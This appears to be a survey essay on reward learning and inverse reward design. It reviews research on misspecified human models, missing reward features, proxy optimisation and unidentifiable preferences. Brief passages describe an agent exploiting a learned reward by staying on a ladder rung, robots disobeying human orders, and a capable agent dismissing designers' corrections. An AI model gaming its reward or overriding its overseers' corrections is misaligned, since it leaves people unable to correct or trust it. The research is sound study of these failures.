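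Spizzirri wants AI systems to form and revise their values, and the concepts they use to express them, through continuous interaction with people. More frequent retraining would not be enough, because the system would still pursue a fixed target between updates. But the builders of such a system would still have to choose a procedure for turning interactions into values. Spizzirri acknowledges that the system's values might drift away from human ones, that people might manipulate it, and that it would still have to choose between conflicting values whenever it acted. Whether anyone can build such a system is an open question.

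Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed description must fail, and thinks such a description is often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards under roughly the same conditions.

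## How much harm a wrong model of the designer does

No one in this debate expects the model of the designer to be exactly right, but they disagree about how much its errors affect the inferred reward. Engineers can make agents safer by gradually improving their models of people if small errors in those models cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But if a small error can reverse the inferred reward, a better model doesn't guarantee a safer agent unless it is perfect.

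Most research on this question is about agents that learn from what people do. It is also relevant to IRD, because IRD applies the same kind of model to designers.

### Behaviour that a program misreads

Steinhardt and Evans collected early examples of wrong models leading to wrong inferences in a 2017 post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else keeps forgetting her password, and a program that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that she likes resetting it. A third person takes a drug that doesn't work. She may believe it works, or have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

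They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. She loses 1 point by doing the work, and a program has to infer how much she values finishing. One program assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person would do the task at once or never, so after six days this program assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 point to her. When she did finish, it attributed her whole sequence of choices to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. Another program allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate losses, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

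Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that models her as pursuing the goal could be right every day, but if flaws elsewhere in its model make it wrong on two days, the wrong explanation predicts better. Such a small error can matter this much because the two explanations predict different behaviour on only one day, even though they attribute completely different desires to her.

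A program that understood her goal might make up the difference by predicting finer details, such as which chapters she studies. Steinhardt and Evans consider this a reasonable objection. But they point out that a deeper explanation doesn't always give better predictions, since language models that ignored grammar had predicted the next word better than models built around it.

### A tiny bias that reverses the answer

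*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, a wrong model of a person can make the inferred reward as wrong as it could be. In its example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward depends on a hidden value θ in the same range, and her best choices are low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The robot assumes that she picks better numbers more often, so when it sees her pick 1, it infers that θ is close to 1.

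Now suppose the real person behaves exactly as the robot assumes, except that when θ is near 0, she greatly overvalues the numbers in a small interval right next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never picks from it, so the robot's model describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But the number she picked lies inside the interval, and a θ near 0 now explains it best. The robot's answer is therefore wrong by almost the whole range of possible values.

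The theorem extends this to any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. However small the allowed error in the model, some human bias of that size makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think such a bias is unlikely in practice, because the proof takes the observations as given and places the bias exactly on them. No known psychological process produces biases that way.

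### When errors stay in proportion

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules out these constructions. It then limits the average error over all the data the person might have produced:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person visits. The number c measures how clearly her choices depend on her reward. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the squared reward error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared error. If c is 0.001 and the model error is still 0.01, the limit is 20, which may be too large to be useful.

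The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that once raising a reward weight starts to make a choice less likely, raising it further doesn't make the choice more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even simple tasks can violate the condition. On one map of nine cells, going up from the centre is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

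Hong and colleagues then tested whether the error in the inferred reward stayed in proportion to the error in the model of the person under more natural biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. At each step, she had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. In some runs she underestimated this risk, and in others she cared too little about the future. The program, which assumed neither bias, had to infer the value of the goal. Its reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when the simulated pilot misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly.

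Finally, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate them, treated this imitation as the true human, and gradually mixed its behaviour into a model that assumed nearly perfect play. As the model came closer to the imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible reward.

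These tests are encouraging but easy. In each one, the program had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. In the test with real players, every adjustment also moved the model directly towards behaviour the researchers already knew, a target that engineers improving a model of people don't have.

The mathematical guarantee is also loose. When a person misjudges how her environment works, the theory limits the model error to a multiple of her misjudgement. In the grid worlds, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 points and a discount rate of 0.98, that multiple is 100,000. So the evidence that errors stay small comes mainly from the experiments.

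### Whether the condition fits a designer

IRD's own designer model partly satisfies the condition. Taking the logarithm of its likelihood gives

log P(v | w) = β × w·φ(v) − log Z(w)

The first term is linear in w, and subtracting log Z(w) can only bend it downwards, which is what log-concavity requires. How sharply it bends for a given feature depends on how much that feature's total varies between the proxies Alice might have written. On a map without lava, the lava total doesn't vary, so the curve is flat in that direction, c is 0, and 2/c is infinite. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about features missing from training, even if the designer model is almost perfect.

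The theorem also requires the real Alice to satisfy the condition, and she may not. Suppose she leaves lava out of her reward if she hardly minds it, and adds a penalty if she minds it moderately. If she considers it a disaster, she may also leave it out, because she has put a fence around it or thinks the danger too obvious to mention. An omission is then likely at both ends of the scale and unlikely in the middle, like the upward move on the nine-cell map. This habit is much more ordinary than overvaluing a narrow range of numbers near 1.

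### Errors that standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure reward error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for dirt are very close as numbers, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart, but they lead to the same behaviour if nothing else has a value. Skalse and Abate therefore compare how two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving. Their distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are reversed and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

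By this standard, some errors do no harm. If people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability and the program has only β wrong, it makes every reward too large or too small by the same factor. The ranking is still right, so no decision changes. In the earlier calculation, β affected what Alice's robot believed because an IRD agent has just one proxy to learn from. Skalse and Abate assume that the program sees the person's complete behaviour, and with that unlimited evidence β only sets the scale.

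*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that the same model tolerates more errors if the program only has to find the best behaviour. The person has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, but the exact probabilities don't matter. For example, she could pick the best action 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. By contrast, a program that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors.

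Errors about how much people discount the future are far more dangerous. Suppose a person values tomorrow's points at 99% of today's. She can accept a deal that gives her 990 points today and takes away 1,000 tomorrow, which is worth nothing to her, or she can take 5 points today. She takes the 5 points. A robot that assumes a rate of 98% values the deal at 10 points, so it expects someone with her true reward to accept the deal, and it treats her choice as evidence against that reward. If both amounts in the deal were a hundred times larger, an error a hundred times smaller would have the same effect.

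Errors about how the world works can do the same. A bet that wins 1 point 99.9% of the time and loses 999 points otherwise is worth 0 points on average. If the robot estimates the chance of losing at 0.2%, it values the bet at −1 point. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a very wide class of models, even the smallest error in the discount rate or in the model of the environment can make the inferred reward essentially unrelated to the true one.

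Hong and colleagues had proved that the same two kinds of error stay in proportion. Both results can be true because the two groups measure error differently. Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards and measure the error in the weights, so they count reversing a preference worth 0.005 points as a minor error. But if the person's choices can affect only those 0.005 points, the reversal loses her everything she could have gained, and Skalse and Abate count it in full.

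Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, so a single reward can break the guarantee even though a program might still do well on most rewards. They suggest ruling out rewards with huge stakes that nearly cancel, but designers would then have to be sure that the true reward wasn't one of them.

### The wrong kind of irrationality

People's biases don't necessarily make their goals harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They compared programs that used a correct model of the person's bias with programs that modelled her as rational apart from random noise. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the program would have done better to ignore the person's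 behaviour and keep its prior.

One of their examples is a short-sighted person on a small grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. She can plan only about four steps ahead, so she notices only the bottom reward and walks to it. A program that assumes she considered both rewards concludes that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one, but her walk contains no information about the top reward. A designer who thinks only about a robot's first month could mislead it in the same way. If she left slow damage to the soil out of the reward function, the robot would infer that she had considered the damage and didn't mind.

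A bias often helped the program infer a person's preferences if the program modeled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver with a long planning horizon merged into the next lane whatever her preferences, so the program assigned her real preferences a typical probability of about 25%, no better than guessing among the four possibilities. A driver with a shorter horizon left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise. When the program modeled her horizon correctly, it assigned her real preferences a probability of about 50%.

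In many cases, the program did much better with a model that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength than with the standard assumption. Even modeling the wrong form of a person's short-sightedness worked better than assuming she had none. This supports the proponents' hope that psychology can improve reward inference step by step. But Chan and colleagues simulated people with one known bias each, whereas real designers have several at once.

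### Options the person never had

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she considered both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

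They measured this effect on four grids with lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person picked the best route she knew, and the robot inferred her reward using a wrong list of the routes she could have chosen. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list, over 24 trials for each kind of error.

| Error in the robot's list | Did the person know the best route? | Average loss |
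|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list usually did no harm. It helped slightly on average when the robot only added options and the person knew the best route. But the largest loss in the last row was 24.7 points, more than twelve times the value of the goal.

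In the worst case, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. She knew only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she was choosing from a list that left out the worse route and included several shorter ones with less lava. Her route was the longest on that list and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long journey and as much lava as possible.

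Freedman and colleagues point out that written rewards raise the same problem, because a robot has to assume which other rewards the designer could have written. Suppose Alice's training map does contain lava, but the software she uses to write rewards has no setting for it. Her proxy therefore ignores lava, and the robot following it drives straight across. The robot wrongly assumes that she could have added a lava penalty that would have sent it round. If she minds lava, going round is worth 2 to her and crossing is worth 0. If she doesn't, going round is worth 1 and crossing is worth 2.

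With the right list, the robot learns nothing from her proxy, because she could not have written anything else, and its probability that she minds lava stays at the prior of 50%. With the wrong list, that probability falls to 14% when β is 1 and to about 1 in 22,000 when β is 5.

A robot can detect some of these mistakes. If the person picks an option that isn't on its list, the list must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe plan. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest checking the list with the person, and making it too long rather than too short. A long list makes the worst case rarer, but it wouldn't help Alice, whose robot goes wrong because it assumes she had an option that she didn't.

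### Mistaking means for ends

People often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because this helps a program learn faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this error can lead to the worst possible behaviour even when the reward for progress is slight.

The example has three states, which a gardening robot can illustrate. The robot gets 100 points for planting a tree, but it first has to spend a day digging and loses 1 point for damaging the lawn. After planting, it waits an average of 100 days for the next sapling. A robot with the true reward digs for one day, plants the next day and then waits, which earns 99 points every 102 days on average, or 0.97 a day.

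Suppose Alice wants to encourage the robot, so she writes a proxy reward that gives it 2 points for each day of digging. The robot would average 1 point a day if it planted (102 points every 102 days) but earns 2 a day if it only digs, so it digs forever. Under her true reward, it loses 1 point a day, and no other behavior would score lower.

The theorem concerns proxies that mix the true reward with each state's value, meaning the rewards a person expects to follow from it. Any share of value in the mixture, however small, leaves the robot stuck at the intermediate step if the final goal is rewarding enough and recurs rarely enough. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to two conditions: the best states are hard to revisit, and the robot can easily return to some intermediate state that has high value but gives little reward.

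Learned rewards have the same weakness. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to favour the one that leaves it better placed for the future. The usual learning method assumes people count only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if every clip shows a single step, this method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

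The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version for future work. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a 1999 method for rewarding progress that never changes which behaviour is best, or newer models of human choice that account for people's expectations about the future. But where the two conditions hold, even a model that separates means from ends almost perfectly may not be good enough.

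IRD gives some protection here because the robot never takes the digging bonus literally. If it dug once and planted one tree in training, it can infer that Alice wanted the combination, but it can hardly tell whether she values digging or merely tolerates it. It therefore depends on its prior again, which is still better than being sure that digging is good.

### From demonstrations to written rewards

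The experiments with real or simulated people used demonstrations on small tasks, and a written reward differs from a demonstration in ways that help and hurt. A designer has time to think, and she can watch what her proxy reward does and revise it. The robot also doesn't have to work out whether a movement was a choice or a reflex. But unrelated slips can cancel out across the many actions in a demonstration, whereas a proxy is a single observation, and one wrong belief or missing software setting can affect every part of it. The theorem that keeps errors in proportion averages over many possible sets of data, so it doesn't guarantee the same for the single set a robot sees.

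Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward weights but not the harm it causes. They explain that some environments greatly amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so the harm can't be bounded without knowing which environment the agent will act in. A superhuman agent could reach or create environments that amplify these differences.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of how the harm from a wrong reward depends on the agent's power. An agent can produce happiness and beauty within a fixed budget, so more of one means less of the other. People value the sum of the two, but the agent maximises happiness alone. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the agent ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the world starts with 2 of each, the same agent raises the total slightly,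 from 4 to about 4.25. In both cases beauty can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. If a more powerful agent with the same reward could drive beauty down to −10 under the same budget, the total would be about −5.7.

Van Roy recommends that agents keep learning while they act. He points out in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), that King Midas's story could have ended well if the genie had asked whether he really wanted his food to turn to gold. Asking works when the agent knows that it might be wrong. But the agent calculates its uncertainty with the same model of the designer that may have caused its mistake. A robot that puts the chance that Alice minds lava at 1 in 22,000 has almost no reason to ask her.

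## When the true goal is missing from the hypotheses

A robot can accurately model how Alice makes mistakes and still go wrong because none of its candidate rewards describes what she wants. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the candidates with one another, and their probabilities always add up to one. If they are all wrong, probability still shifts to the one that best predicts the evidence.

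### Certainty about the wrong reward

Suppose Alice's robot crosses her back garden every evening and she chooses its route. The lawn takes one minute and the dirt path takes two. The robot's reward space has two features, minutes and grass, and the robot initially considers two reward functions equally likely. Both subtract 1 point per minute, and one also subtracts 2 points for crossing the grass.

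Alice prefers the path because the lawn route passes the window of the room where her baby sleeps, not because she cares about the grass. The noise lowers her score for the lawn by 3 points, but the robot has no feature for noise. Her true score is −4 for the lawn and −2 for the path, so with β at 1 she picks the path 88% of the time.

The candidate that ignores grass predicts that she will pick the path 27% of the time, and the candidate that penalises grass predicts 73%. Each time she picks the path, the odds that she minds grass are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and each time she picks the lawn they are divided by e. After 100 evenings, in which she picks the path 88 times and the lawn 12 times, the odds are e⁷⁶ to 1, or about 10³³ to 1, so the robot is practically certain that she minds grass, even though she doesn't.

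The same thing happens in general. Let D₁ and D₂ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences between a person's real behaviour and the predictions of two candidates. After n independent observations, the evidence favours the second candidate by a factor whose logarithm is, on average,

n × (D₁ − D₂)

In the garden, D₁ is 0.83 and D₂ is 0.07, so the logarithm grows by 0.76 each evening. This growth depends only on the difference between the two errors, so the robot would become just as certain if both candidates predicted Alice's choices much worse but the difference stayed the same.

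In the front garden, the dirt path, unlike the lawn, runs under the baby's window. The robot is too confident to ask Alice first and takes the path, which leaves her 4 points worse off than the lawn would.

Correcting the robot there doesn't lead it to the truth either. Suppose it considers every possible grass penalty, and Alice chooses its route equally often in both gardens. She picks the path 88% of the time at the back and 2% at the front, an average of 45%. The penalty that best fits these choices is 0.8. A robot with that penalty crosses the lawn in both gardens, so it now wakes the baby at the back. More such evenings only make it surer of that penalty.

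### Too few features and too many

Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error by simulating a human who gives orders to a robot. At the start of each run, the program drew the human's true weights on ten features from a bell curve. In each round, it drew new feature values for ten actions. The human's β was 2 on a scale where 0 means perfect rationality, and this is equivalent to a β of 0.5 in the IRD formula. The robot acted on the weights that made her orders so far most probable, which takes less computation than using the full posterior.

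Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with too few features disobeyed too often, and such a robot can do worse than an obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model. It still outperformed the robot that always obeyed, and it eventually gained as much from its independence as a robot with the right features.

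A robot that maximises a weighted sum of features can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Imagine three actions whose two listed features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action scores highest if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first does if they add up to less, so the middle action is never the single best choice. If the human orders the middle action because it is quiet, which is not a listed feature, the robot will disobey her however often she repeats the order. Adding features makes it more likely that some set of weights fits the human's orders, so the robot disobeys less. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

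### What happens to the values nobody listed

A missing feature does more harm as the agent becomes more powerful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a minimum value. The agent's proxy reward covers only some of the attributes.

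Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state as the robot optimises its proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could increase its score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

This need not be a disaster if the floors are high. The second theorem concerns how low people's true utility can go. It requires that, ignoring the floors, the affordable states at or above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low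 enough. Conversely, if every incomplete proxy has this effect, the condition must hold.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. The added benefit per unit of resources from raising an attribute has to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Utility and resource use also each have to be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit must never get close to zero.

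Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement might raise the total at first, since the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. But the proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which lowers the total to 14.1. In their own simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

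The theorem is about a fixed proxy, but it also applies to a Bayesian robot whose candidate reward functions all omit the same attribute. Their average omits it too, so a robot that maximises average reward has an incomplete proxy whatever its posterior. Risk-averse planning doesn't help. The cautious robot avoided lava because some of its candidates penalised lava, but if no candidate includes diversity, the worst-case reward doesn't depend on it.

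Neth thinks the condition of the second theorem is too weak because it guarantees harm only when the floors are low, and in reality they may not be. Neth also thinks it is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a condition that compares the outcome with the present. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. In the website example, the best state with no diversity scores about 17.3, with the other three attributes sharing the resources equally. A site that starts at 18 or 19 therefore gets worse if it gives up diversity completely.

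Listing every attribute people value doesn't remove the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. If people value 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and a and b can add up to at most 10, the agent puts everything into b. People get 10 when they could have had 20. This error is less serious for reward inference than a missing attribute, because an agent can learn trade-off rates from a person's choices but can't learn the weight of an attribute missing from its hypotheses.

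Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to make an incomplete proxy safe. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. In the second, the human keeps replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions. Neth objects that the human would need to be able to measure every attribute, and people use proxies largely because they can't.

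### Noticing that no candidate fits

A robot that could detect when its list of features was incomplete could fall back on obedience. Milli and colleagues designed a check based on the fact that their robot follows the first order it receives whenever some weights in its reward space would make that order the best one. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and calculates whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first. If it would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of them, it assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying indefinitely. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

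The check gets weaker as the list of features grows. With two features and ten actions, an action whose features are in the middle of the range can't be the best under any weights, so an order to take it shows that something is wrong. But with nine random features, each of the ten actions is the best under some set of weights. A robot that has nine of the human's ten features therefore always passes the check.

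In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) points out that the check also misses errors in other parts of the program. Suppose a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as one action. The robot sees her choose this action every time and predicts her perfectly, so it passes. When it acts for itself, it performs the worse version in every round, and the losses have no limit. The check was never meant to detect a faulty list of actions, but the example shows that a robot can't use its predictions to find a mistake that also affects how it records the evidence.

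Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, take a more general approach. Their robot infers a joint posterior over β and the reward. Its estimate of β is high if some candidate reward explains what the person does, and low if none does, because her behaviour then looks nearly random under all of them. In their example, a person pushes a household robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for the distance to the table. It therefore estimates a low β and learns little from the push, whereas an ordinary Bayesian robot would take the push as evidence for one of its wrong candidates. They applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints, using reward spaces with few dimensions.

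Alice's gardens show when this works. If the robot sees only the back garden, the candidate that penalises grass fits her choices perfectly with a β of 2 instead of 1, so the robot would conclude that she dislikes grass and is more reliable than it had assumed. If it sees equally many evenings in both gardens, the best fit from either of its two original candidates has a β of about 0.2, so her choices look almost random. The robot needs varied evidence to discover that its list of candidates is incomplete, but an IRD robot has only a single written reward as evidence.

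Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that it gets worse with a richer reward space. The more candidates a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them roughly fits a given input, and the robot can then treat the remaining misfit as slight noise. It needs much more input before every candidate fits poorly. A low β is also ambiguous, because a careless person produces one too. An agent far more capable than its designers would often be right to think they had made a mistake, so it might dismiss their corrections when it should be looking for a missing feature.

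### A prior over every program

Proponents can reply that designers should make the reward space broad enough to guarantee that it includes the true reward. In the limit, the prior would cover every reward a computer program can compute. A standard way to do this gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler rewards start out more probable. If any program computes the true reward, that reward starts with a probability above zero, and the right evidence can raise it.

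Broader hypothesis spaces solve some problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about a robot that sees terrain only as colour values. One extra feature, the product of the red and green values, would let it penalise grass and lava but still reward the yellow target, since only yellow contains both. A prior over all programs includes that rule and every other rule about colours. But even this prior covers only rewards that depend on what the robot can measure. If a red brick path has the same colour values as lava, no program that receives only colours can give the two different scores.

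To compare the programs with the evidence, the robot would still need a designer model and a normalising constant for each program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the planning needed to compute that constant as a bottleneck even when the candidate rewards are weighted sums. One of their approximations worked better when it included the behaviour that each candidate reward would produce, but this adds a planning problem for each one.

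There are too many candidates for an exact calculation to be feasible. About 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs are 100 bits or shorter, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 80,000 years to test them all. Some programs also never finish running, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

An agent could search for good candidates without testing them all. AssistanceZero dealt with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses this way, but those houses had a convenient structure, with one type of block in each cell. A search through all programs would have to ignore nearly all of them, possibly including the true reward. Carey thinks exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and expects designers to rely on many approximations. These approximations would have to be free of bugs and let the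 agent learn everything important in every future situation where its values might be wrong.

People would also have to teach the agent far more. Suppose the program for the true reward is longer than a wrong rival's by 10,000 bits, about a paragraph or two of text. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the rival. If each observation is three times as probable under the true reward as under the rival, the agent needs about 6,300 observations before it favours the true reward, compared with seven when the prior odds were 1,000 to 1.

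All of these observations also have to distinguish the truth from the rival. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A candidate reward can agree with people about the three safe settings and still score the crash highest. People can show the agent how they value the safe settings any number of times without giving it evidence against this candidate. With 20 switches, there are more than a million settings to check.

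Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information people would have to supply in an extreme case, where learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In simplified form, their bound is

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of achieving any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows with the gap between the value people require and the value they would get from an agent with an unrelated goal. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, people then have to supply at least 2.3 million bits, and if it is one in a billion, at least 2.3 billion. They need so many because any particular safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the agent has to know about a great many alternatives.

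The bound covers any fixed reward that an agent constructs from a message of limited length, including the average reward of a Bayesian posterior. But it assumes that preferences over different outcomes are independent, which real preferences aren't. Someone who objects to one train crash objects to others, and a prior that favours short programs can make use of these patterns. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes are grouped and those within a group have the same value. They expect the requirement to remain enormous, though they still assume the groups are independent.

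How far a prior over programs generalises depends on the programming language. A rule that takes 5 bits in one language may take 100 in another, which changes its prior weight by a factor of 2⁹⁵. Cross and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any reward function arbitrarily high or low. In the lava and railway crash examples, the agent has no evidence to correct its prior, so the choice of language determines what it does.

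## Whether intelligence and data settle what people want

In the lava and railway examples, the agent had no evidence about the case that mattered. A superhuman agent might have far more evidence, because it could read what people have written, watch what they do and perhaps examine their brains. Proponents hope it could then work out the true reward from a crude starting model, by learning what people want and how they make mistakes at the same time.

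According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, no type of data shows a reward function directly, so the agent needs one of Armstrong's bridging assumptions to connect the data to the reward function. If the agent also tries to learn this connection, it has to infer two unknowns, the connection and the reward function, from only one set of observations.

### Every goal fits the evidence

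Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wishes into actions, including her reasoning, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy π, which is what she does in every situation:

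π = p(R)

They suppose that the agent already knows π completely, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer. It has to infer p and R from π.

The theorem is that, for any reward, some planner produces the behaviour the agent has seen. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy π, which proves the theorem. The person's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.

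Suppose a poker player with a strong hand can call or fold, and she calls 88% of the time. If folding is worth 0 to her, at least three explanations fit her behavior.

| Worth of calling | How she chooses | Chance of calling | What a helper should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Favours the better option (β = 2) | 88% | Call |
| −1 | Favours the worse option (β = −2) | 88% | Fold |
| 0 | Calls 88% of the time out of habit | 88% | Either |

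Every hand she plays is equally probable under all three, so the agent's prior odds between them never change.

The same thing happens in IRD. The likelihood of Alice's proxy depends on β × w·φ(v), which stays the same if β and every weight in w change sign. A robot that also had to infer β could not tell an Alice who writes good rewards from one who wants the opposite and writes bad ones. IRD avoids this by assuming that β is positive, but the robot can't check that assumption from her proxy.

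Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example from poker. A player holds a full house that only one pair of cards can beat, but her opponent is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer could probably tell which by watching her play when she can see his cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

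An agent that can't rule out any reward can't reliably limit its losses by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, a helper that tosses a coin to choose between calling and folding loses half the available value on average, whether the player wants to win or lose.

### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

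When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An agent can do the same by using a prior that favours shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a prior doesn't favour the intended explanation.

If a planner and a reward explain a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates that behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore nearly a program for the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. Some useless explanations are almost that short. One pairs a planner that copies her behaviour with a constant reward. Another pairs a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. An agent that adopted this second reward would want her to keep behaving exactly as she does, including her mistakes.

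The intended explanation, which separates her wishes from her biases, is probably longer than the copying planner. It would have to record, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for something, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the prior favours the copying planner by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Both predict the same behaviour, so no observation can reduce those odds. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended explanation is longer but leave this as a conjecture.

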